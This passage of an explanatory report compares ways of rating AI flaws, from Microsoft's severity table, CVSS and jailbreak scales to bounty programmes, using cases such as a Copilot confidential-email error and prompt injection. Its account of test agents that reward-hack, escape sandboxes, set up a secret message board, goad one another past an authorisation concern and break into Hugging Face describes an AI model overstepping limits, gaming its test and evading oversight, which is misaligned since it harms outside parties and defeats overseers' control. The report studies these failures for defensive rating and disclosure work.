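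The error involved no attack, and Microsoft told Knutsson that it gave no one access to information they weren't already allowed to see. *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that NHS England, whose IT support dashboard carried a notice about the error, also said that only the people who wrote the emails could see them and that no patient data had been exposed. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an entry in a public list of AI incidents, uses the more alarming term "privacy breaches", but an AI system wrote that summary, and the NHS statement is more specific.

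The AI severity table has no row for this error, because nobody took another user's data or acted in another user's name. But employers lost a control they were relying on, as they did with the gap in Copilot's audit log. MSRC rated that gap Important even though an honest employee could cause it by accident. MSRC could have defended the same rating for this error.

The error also made other attacks more dangerous. Labels limit what a successful prompt injection can expose, because Copilot can't leak an email it never reads. If an attacker had discovered another vulnerability like EchoLeak during those weeks, they might have reached confidential drafts that Copilot normally couldn't read.

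Copilot can also cause harm when all its controls work. It shows employees only what they have permission to see, but *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports that security experts consider the amount employees can see a problem in itself. Suppose a manager saves a list of planned layoffs in a folder that the whole company can open. Nobody looks there for months, until an employee asks Copilot whether his job is safe and Copilot quotes the list. Every permission check worked correctly, so Microsoft has no faulty code to fix. The company should have restricted the folder, but without Copilot the employee would probably never have found the list.

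### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them as agents in sandboxes that were supposed to cut them off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no human had told them to.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in largely to reward hacking, which Microsoft had listed in 2019 among the failures that involve no attacker. Each of the 898 tasks required an agent to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. The agents improvised a message board inside OpenAI's systems, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

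Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating. But some had read online that the test's grader also checked how an agent found its answer, so they kept searching, including on other companies' servers. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, and the break-in didn't raise the agents' scores.

For Hugging Face, this was an ordinary attack in most respects. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and service credentials. The company closed the flaws, replaced the credentials and informed law enforcement. It didn't know which model was behind the attack when it published the disclosure on July 16. OpenAI made the connection four days later.

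Microsoft had no part in the incident, but its schemes are easy to apply to it. Hugging Face's flaws let an outsider run code on its servers. If a Microsoft service had the same flaws, MSRC could classify them under its older bug bars and would probably rate them highly. The same goes for the flaw in the third-party software that the agents used to reach the internet, which OpenAI reported to the software's maker.

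No row in Microsoft's AI severity table quite fits the agents' conduct. The closest is prompt injection, and something like it happened in the test. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authorisation, and another posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that agents didn't consistently distrust goals that came from other agents. But the prompt injection row covers an attacker who plants instructions to get at another user's data or account, and here the instructions came from another agent in the same test. Microsoft's taxonomy for agents would supply names for the conduct, such as insufficient isolation, but no ratings.

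The weeks before the break-in are the best argument for rating conduct as well. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and saw forbidden internet access. By July 4, the agents had overloaded an internal service until it failed. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. Its staff responded as one would to vulnerabilities, by blocking a known way of gaining extra privileges, removing exposed credentials and later rebuilding the service. Then the tests resumed, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet. Within days they were inside Hugging Face.

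Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

If OpenAI had used a scale that rated agents setting up a secret channel as severe, someone might have stopped the tests in May or June, before any outsider lost data. But this is speculation. The leaders who handled the July security incident didn't know about the message board, and a rating wouldn't have helped unless the report had reached them.

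The remedies also differed from ordinary fixes. OpenAI quarantined the main model, delayed some of its training runs and put more computing power into monitoring what its models write while they reason. An engineer can test whether a patched flaw still lets an attacker run code, but it's much harder to establish that a model has stopped looking for new flaws.

### Harms too small to report

Suppose an assistant summarises 10 million documents a day, and one summary in 10,000 contains an error that wastes half an hour of the reader's time. These figures are invented but not extreme for a popular product.

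mistakes per day = 10,000,000 × 0.0001 = 1,000

hours lost per day = 1,000 × 0.5 = 500

Over a year, that makes 365,000 mistakes and 182,500 lost hours, about what a hundred full-time employees work in a year. Yet someone who asks for four summaries a day gets a bad one only about once every seven years. If she reports it, MSRC sees one wrong summary that wasted half an hour, and it wouldn't rate that highly.

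Bias is even harder to see from a single report. Suppose the assistant gets one in 10,000 documents wrong for native speakers of English and two in 10,000 for everyone else. How many summaries would someone have to check to notice? A standard formula for comparing two error rates, *p* and *q*, gives the number needed from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

number per group = 7.84 × (*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) / (*p* − *q*)²

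With these rates, the answer is about 235,000 summaries. Our user would need 160 years to collect that many. The company that runs the assistant handles enough for both groups in just over an hour, if the groups are the same size. So in practice only the company can detect the difference, and it must still find out which summaries are wrong. At two minutes each, checking them all would take one person almost nine years.

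The AI Red Team's tests for bias have been much smaller. In one, Bullwinkel and colleagues asked an image generator for pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without specifying a gender. They ran each request 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. The paper prints four of the pictures and gives no counts.

Fifty pictures are enough to detect a strong bias. If 40 of the 50 secretaries were women, the generator's true share of women would probably lie between two thirds and nine tenths, well above half. But the test doesn't show whether half is the right target. In a country where nine in ten secretaries are women, the same generator would draw too few women to match the workforce and too many for an even split.

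Bullwinkel and colleagues think this sort of harm is common but hard to measure, for three reasons. A tester who gets one harmful answer doesn't know how often the same request, or a similar one, would produce another. She usually can't tell why the model gave the answer, so she can't predict what else would trigger it. And people disagree about what counts as harm, so she needs a detailed policy to judge it by. Bullwinkel and colleagues contrast this with ordinary vulnerabilities, which testers can usually reproduce, explain and rate without much trouble.

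The team's software, PyRIT, helps with the first of these problems by sending many variations of a request and using another model to score the answers. The scoring works well for obvious hate speech but is less reliable for specialised subjects such as medicine, where the team has needed experts. The team also tested a model in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch and found that its refusals carried over surprisingly well from English to the other three. The team doesn't know whether they would carry over to languages with less training data.

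Dependence and loss of skill can cause harm even when the product makes no mistakes. If Maria's assistant runs the payroll perfectly for three years, her colleagues who used to do it by hand may leave or forget how. If the service then goes down for a week, nobody gets paid, though the assistant never gave a wrong answer that anyone could have reported. Microsoft's taxonomy for agents lists this harm as organisational knowledge loss, but it isn't among the eleven kinds of content in the severity document.

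### Reporting flaws instead of vulnerabilities

Several researchers want companies to accept reports of a much wider class of problems, which they call flaws. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, define a flaw as unexpected behaviour that lies outside a model's intended purpose and scope, whether or not there was an attacker. The vendor would have to publish what the model is for, how well it should work and which problems the vendor doesn't plan to solve, and anyone could then report a departure from that.

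The definition depends on error rates, because everyone expects a machine-learning model to make some mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a vendor promises that its virus scanner will wrongly flag no more than one harmless program in 1,000. A customer who reports a single wrongly flagged program has not found a flaw. But if she tests 100,000 harmless programs and the scanner flags 300, she has found a flaw because the promise allows only about 100, even though each mistake is trivial.

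A reporter submits examples of the bad behaviour, and the vendor accepts them or rejects them, perhaps as unrepresentative. Cattell and colleagues would let the reporter appeal to an independent panel, which could look at the vendor's confidential data and decide. They also want automatic checks that rerun the examples on later versions of the model, since a flaw can come back. John Russell could have appealed to such a panel after Microsoft closed the cases on his four Copilot findings. He might still have lost, at least on the system prompt finding, because Microsoft had published that exclusion.

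A weakness in the proposal is that the vendor writes the promises, so a vendor that promises little has few flaws. One of the paper's example scope statements is for a language model with no protections, and it puts prompt injection out of scope. To counter this, Cattell and colleagues suggest that once enough people use a model for some purpose, failures in that use should become reportable even if the vendor never intended it. They don't say how many people are enough.

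Longpre and colleagues go further and accept everything: flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents. They compared 12 existing reporting systems, not including Microsoft's, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations in the summer of 2025. They found that the forms had between seven and 53 fields, and that even experienced AI researchers often didn't know where to send a report. A researcher whose finding affected several companies' models had to fill in a separate form for each.

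Their own form, FLARE-AI, begins by asking whether the problem has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine what the form asks next. The reporter has to fill in only six fields and can send the result to many companies and public databases at once.

The cases in this section come out roughly as follows under the different definitions:

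| Case | Microsoft's AI severity table | A flaw for Cattell and colleagues? | Harm so far, and use to someone malicious, as Longpre and colleagues ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pupil gets a homework helper to swear | Content issue, no rating | Yes, if the maker promised clean language | Hardly any harm; some use |
| Copilot summarises confidential emails | No row | Yes | Harm disputed; some use alongside another attack |
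| Agents under test break into another company | No row for their conduct | Yes | Harm; obvious use |
| Summaries are wrong twice as often for one group | Content issue (fairness), no rating | Depends on the accuracy the maker promised | Harm; little use |
| Staff forget how to run the payroll | Not listed | No, the assistant works as intended | Harm; little use |

The email case fits Cattell and colleagues' definition particularly well, because Microsoft itself said that Copilot's behaviour "did not meet our intended Copilot experience". The payroll case is the hardest, because FLARE-AI would accept the report but it isn't obvious what anyone at Microsoft could do with it.

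### Reasons to keep the definition narrow

The most practical objection to a wider definition is the workload. If users reported one in a hundred of the wrong summaries in the example above, a single product would generate 3,650 reports a year, well above the 2,531 eligible bounty reports for all Microsoft products in the year to June 2026. Staff who read complaints about summaries would have less time for vulnerabilities like EchoLeak.

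Cattell and colleagues largely agree about single mistakes. They write that a report of one email missed by a spam filter is of little use to anyone, and that even thousands of missed emails may not change much. They propose asking for a set of examples that a computer can check. This would reduce the number of reports, but it would also exclude most of the people who experience the harm, including our user, who has only one bad summary. FLARE-AI is easier to fill in, but Longpre and colleagues concede that some recipients will need more information than one form can collect. They haven't yet measured whether their form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

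A narrow definition also makes it easier to hold a company to its duties. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software makers to have a process for disclosing vulnerabilities. It is much easier for a regulator to check whether a company fixed a flaw that let outsiders read customers' files than whether it fixed an image generator's stereotyped pictures of secretaries. This is a good reason to keep vague complaints out of the ratings, but it doesn't apply to the Copilot email error, because Microsoft knew what had gone wrong and could check that the fix worked.

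The last objection is that security engineers shouldn't decide what is fair. Cattell and colleagues point out that reports of bias can be biased too, because a reporter can pick the examples that suit her. Some disputes also have no neutral answer. If supporters of one political party break a platform's rules more often than supporters of another, a moderation model can't both apply the rules equally and remove the same share of posts from each side. Longpre and colleagues admit that any list of reportable flaws reflects somebody's view of acceptable behaviour.

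But Microsoft's ratings already contain value judgements. For example, Microsoft rates a stolen model higher than a stolen medical record. People could reasonably disagree with that choice, yet MSRC staff can apply it because it is written in a table. The Office of Responsible AI could write a similar table for harmful content, and MSRC staff would then only have to look up the rating.

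## Would another scoring method rate AI flaws better?

Microsoft's table is one of many schemes for describing AI flaws, and several of the others don't score them. They name and catalogue each kind of attack so that two teams can tell whether they mean the same thing. A company also needs scores to choose which flaw to fix first. The names still matter for scoring, because people who disagree about what a flaw is will probably disagree about how bad it is.

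### Catalogues of attacks

MITRE ATLAS grew out of the threat matrix Microsoft helped write in 2020. The matrix used the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of hacking methods. Each column is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting in, running instructions or taking data out, and the entries below it are ways to achieve that goal. ATLAS keeps the columns and adds case studies. An investigator could use it to describe the theft of Maria's salary file as a series of steps, from studying her assistant to sending the file away.

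The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge, and by the stage of a model's life when they happen. The 2025 edition of its taxonomy covers predictive and generative AI separately. The usual three goals are breaking availability, integrity and privacy. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds misuse, where someone gets a model to do what its maker has forbidden. Jailbreaks fit naturally under misuse, but they have no natural place in a scheme built only on confidentiality, integrity and availability.

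OWASP publishes top-ten lists of security risks, including one for applications built on language models and one for agents. These lists rank whole classes of risk, so a class's position doesn't show how severe an individual flaw is. For example, prompt injection is first on the 2025 list for language models, but a prompt injection that only makes a furniture chatbot answer in pirate verse is harmless.

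Indirect prompt injection appears in all of these schemes, under different headings:

| Scheme | Where indirect prompt injection falls | What the heading describes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AI severity table | Prompt injection, under inference manipulation | Tampering with a model's answers |
| Microsoft's taxonomy for agents | An existing security failure | The kind of damage |
| MITRE ATLAS | A subtype of prompt injection, under "Execution" | A step in an attack |
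| NIST's taxonomy | A class of its own, for generative AI | An outsider who controls what the model reads |
| OWASP's list for language models | Prompt injection, together with direct injection and jailbreaks | A weakness in handling input |
| OWASP's list for agents | Mainly "Agent Goal Hijack" | The result |

Only Microsoft's severity table goes on to say how urgent a particular case is.

### A score for agents

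CVSS can give a number to any of these injections, but its eight properties say nothing about whether the flawed system can act alone or remember things. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System tries to add this. In the draft of 2025, version 0.5, a rater gives an agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten traits, including its autonomy, its memory and its use of tools. The total is combined with the CVSS score:

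AI score = (CVSS score + agent score) / 2 × threat multiplier

The multiplier reflects how far attackers have got in exploiting the flaw. Suppose the multiplier is 1, the flaw has a CVSS score of 9.3, and Maria's fairly simple assistant has an agent score of 5. The result is (9.3 + 5) / 2 = 7.15. The same salary file has leaked, but the flaw is rated less severe than under CVSS alone. The score would stay at 9.3 only if the assistant scored nearly the maximum on every trait.

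OWASP reasonably argues that a more autonomous agent can do more damage if hijacked. But averaging is an odd way to account for this, because the agent's traits can lower a serious flaw's score as well as raise a minor one's. A flaw with a CVSS score of 2 would get a 6 in the most agentic system possible.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Jailbreaks have had no common rating scale, and in June 2026 this became a problem for the US government. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of its Mythos model, which has strong hacking abilities. Within days, officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken Fable 5. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic cut off public access, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026).

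People disagreed widely about how serious the jailbreak was. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* called it minor at most. Amazon had reworded a security exercise, and less capable models, including the open-source Kimi K2.7, could find the same security holes. In *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*, Ma (2026) reports that the head of a cybersecurity company denied it was a jailbreak and said the research was for defence.

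When Anthropic announced the model's return, it said it had started developing a shared severity standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in its Glasswing programme. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* dates the announcement to June 30 and describes the proposal as explicitly modelled on CVSS. Anthropic then published an early draft, which Mitchell (2026) reported on July 3 in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

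In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Frontier Model Forum has six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls Anthropic's draft "strikingly similar" but couldn't confirm that Anthropic had a hand in the Forum's version. Both use four factors:

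| Factor | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Nothing new | Anthropic: expert-level output with severe consequences. Forum: about what the model could do without safeguards |
| Breadth: how many kinds of attack does it work for? | A single vulnerability or target | Forum: at least two unrelated kinds of attack, without a redesign |
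| Ease of use: how much work remains for the attacker? | Forum: a skilled person has to steer the model | Forum: a novice can start an automated attack |
| Ease of discovery: how hard is the technique to obtain? | Anthropic: months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is public |

Anthropic adds up the four scores to get a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Staff may not lower the level afterwards, but they may raise it, for instance if no fix is likely soon or if combining the jailbreak with another finding makes it worse. Microsoft reserves the right to depart from its bug bar in either direction.

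The Forum scores each factor from 0 to 3 and combines them into a rating from low to critical. It is taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks.

### Measured against a moving baseline

Anthropic and the Forum both treat capability gain as the most important factor. If it is zero, Anthropic stops scoring and rates the finding CJS-0, however easy or widespread the technique is. The Forum sends findings that score zero back to ordinary security ratings and platform policies.

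Anthropic has a good reason not to count every bypass as serious. Fable 5's classifiers, the separate AI systems that block dangerous requests, also deliberately block some harmless and low-risk ones. Someone who gets past them may have obtained only help that Anthropic would have liked to give, so a scale that rated every bypass as serious would penalise a company for being cautious.

However, the baseline changes as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. A model that does the same thing today provides no gain, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

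This makes sense for deciding what to fix now, but it makes old ratings hard to compare with new ones. It also means that ratings can fall when the world becomes more dangerous. If a rival company releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, attackers can use that instead, so each jailbreak of the well-guarded model gains them less and is rated lower. Microsoft's table doesn't have this problem, because the value of a stolen file doesn't depend on what other software can do.

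Both frameworks are also limited to cyberattacks. A jailbreak that produces instructions for making a toxic gas has neither a CJS level nor a Microsoft severity rating. Like MSRC, Anthropic excludes leaked system prompts, and it publishes its own system prompts.

A third approach ignores the consequences almost entirely. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for generative AI, scores a jailbreak by how widely and how well it works. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives this formula:

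score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects it works on + 0.3 × quality of the output)

In 0DIN's example, a technique that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with output of 80% quality, scores 6.95. Another technique might work on only one of those models and one subject, but give perfect instructions for shutting down a power station. Its third term would be zero because it can't be adapted to other subjects, so it would score 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0 + 0.3) = 3.65, even though most people would want to fix it first.

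The formula is still useful to someone who receives a lot of reports, because most of it is counting. 0DIN uses it to sort hundreds of submissions a month and has connected it to PyRIT, the Microsoft AI Red Team's testing software.

### One leak and one jailbreak

Two invented cases show how much the methods differ. In one, an email makes Maria's AI assistant send a salary file to an attacker while she is at lunch. In the other, a Copilot user persuades the model to drop its refusal and find security holes in a program. Other public models would also have found those holes.

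Under Microsoft's table, the leak is Critical because it is zero-click and exposes another user's data. The jailbreak gets no rating, whether or not MSRC investigates the answer as harmful content.

**CVSS.** For the leak, some answers are clear: the attack works over a network, needs no privileges and no action by Maria, and causes a high loss of confidentiality. Three answers are judgement calls. Two of them, the spread of the damage and the loss of integrity, are the ones that divided Microsoft and NVD over EchoLeak. The third is whether an attack counts as complex if it works only three times in ten. Version 3.1 of the formula gives these scores:

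| Does the damage spread? | Is there a small loss of integrity? | Attack is simple | Attack is complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| No | Yes | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Yes | No | 8.6 | 6.8 |
| Yes | Yes | 9.3 | 7.5 |

In the top row, for example, rating the attack as complex reduces the number for ease of attack from 3.89 to 2.22, which lowers the rounded score from 7.5 to 5.9. A careful rater could defend any of the eight scores, which range from "Medium" to "Critical" in CVSS's labels.

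The jailbreak is harder to score. Suppose the attack is simple and requires an ordinary account. If the rater finds no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, the score is 0.0. If she counts the bypassed safeguard as a small loss of integrity, it is 4.3. If she also counts total damage to the computers that someone might later attack, it is 9.9. That last score stretches the rules, which count only the damage an attacker can confidently achieve with the flaw, but it probably best reflects what worries governments.

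On the jailbreak scale, Maria's leak is best treated as out of scope, or CJS-0, because the attacker gets a file rather than a new hacking ability. This is a judgement call too, since Anthropic lists sending out stolen data as a prohibited use. The jailbreak is also CJS-0, provided other models can find the same vulnerabilities.

The rating depends on that proviso. If the rater thinks the model found even slightly more than competing models would, she has to score the other three factors, and an easy, public technique that works on many kinds of flaw rates as severe on all three. A small disagreement about the baseline could therefore move the finding from informational to something much more serious.

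| Method | The salary leak | The jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's table | Critical | No rating |
| CVSS | 5.9 to 9.3 | 0.0, 4.3 or 9.9 |
| Anthropic's draft | Out of scope, or CJS-0 | CJS-0, or higher if the baseline is in dispute |

For the leak, Microsoft's table seems clearly best, because raters have to answer the fewest questions and those questions are the right ones. For a jailbreak, the new scales are better, since they at least take into account what the attacker gained. According to Kumari, Microsoft thinks companies should judge such incidents by their consequences and not by the technique. The jailbreak scales partly do that, and Microsoft could adopt one without changing any row of its table.

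### Would two raters agree?

There seems to be no published study of whether people give the same AI flaw the same severity score. The nearest evidence concerns CVSS and ordinary software. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder et al., 2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they scored some CVSS metrics inconsistently, even for very common types of vulnerability. In a follow-up survey of 59 of these users, 68% gave the same vulnerabilities different severity ratings than they had the first time.

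Raters will probably do no better with AI flaws. The raters in that survey used a standard with years of guidance behind it, and the flaws they rated behave the same way every time. A rater using the jailbreak scales has to know what every other public model can do that week.

A study of agreement would also have to allow for luck. In the comparison by Tripwire, 80.7% of Microsoft's vulnerabilities were Important. Suppose two raters only had to decide whether each flaw was Important, and each said yes to that share at random without opening the reports. They would both say yes about 65.1% of the time (0.807²) and both say no about 3.7% of the time (0.193²), so they would agree on about 68.8% of the flaws. So 80% agreement between real raters would be less impressive than it sounds. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by luck and 1 for perfect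 agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement by luck) / (1 − agreement by luck) = (0.80 − 0.688) / (1 − 0.688) ≈ 0.36

While their framework is still a draft, the Forum's members could easily run such a study by giving the same twenty jailbreaks to raters at all six companies.

Microsoft's bug bar should do fairly well by this test, because staff look up most answers in a table instead of estimating them. But raters who use the same table can agree and still be wrong. For example, everyone at MSRC could agree that Maria's false meeting time gets no rating, even though it would cause her to miss the meeting.

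### What other companies pay for

Google's AI bounty rules of October 2025 resemble Microsoft's. They pay most for what Google calls rogue actions, where an attacker makes an AI product do something to a victim's account or data, such as unlocking their front door. The top award for a flagship product was $20,000 before bonuses. Google pays nothing for jailbreaks or harmful content and asks people to report them inside the product.

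OpenAI's security bounty excludes jailbreaks too. In March 2026 the company added a Safety Bug Bounty, which covers agents that an attacker's text can hijack, but only if the attack works at least half the time. The injection that works three times in ten would not qualify. OpenAI pays for jailbreaks in separate campaigns. In 2025, for instance, it offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak (one that works across a range of forbidden requests) to get ChatGPT's agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers.

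Anthropic has gone furthest in paying for jailbreaks. In May 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that defeated its safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It now also takes reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through the bounty platform HackerOne. It handles ordinary vulnerabilities in its products separately.

A company that paid for every jailbreak might need a large budget. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that one of its authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. A severity scale could help by letting a company pay only for jailbreaks above a certain level.

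An agent that does damage without an attacker is the hardest case for all these programmes. OpenAI's safety bounty can cover other harmful actions by its agents if the harm is plausible and material, so it might pay a researcher who found one deleting a customer's old records. Microsoft would probably pay her nothing, because its severity table has no row for damage done without an attacker.
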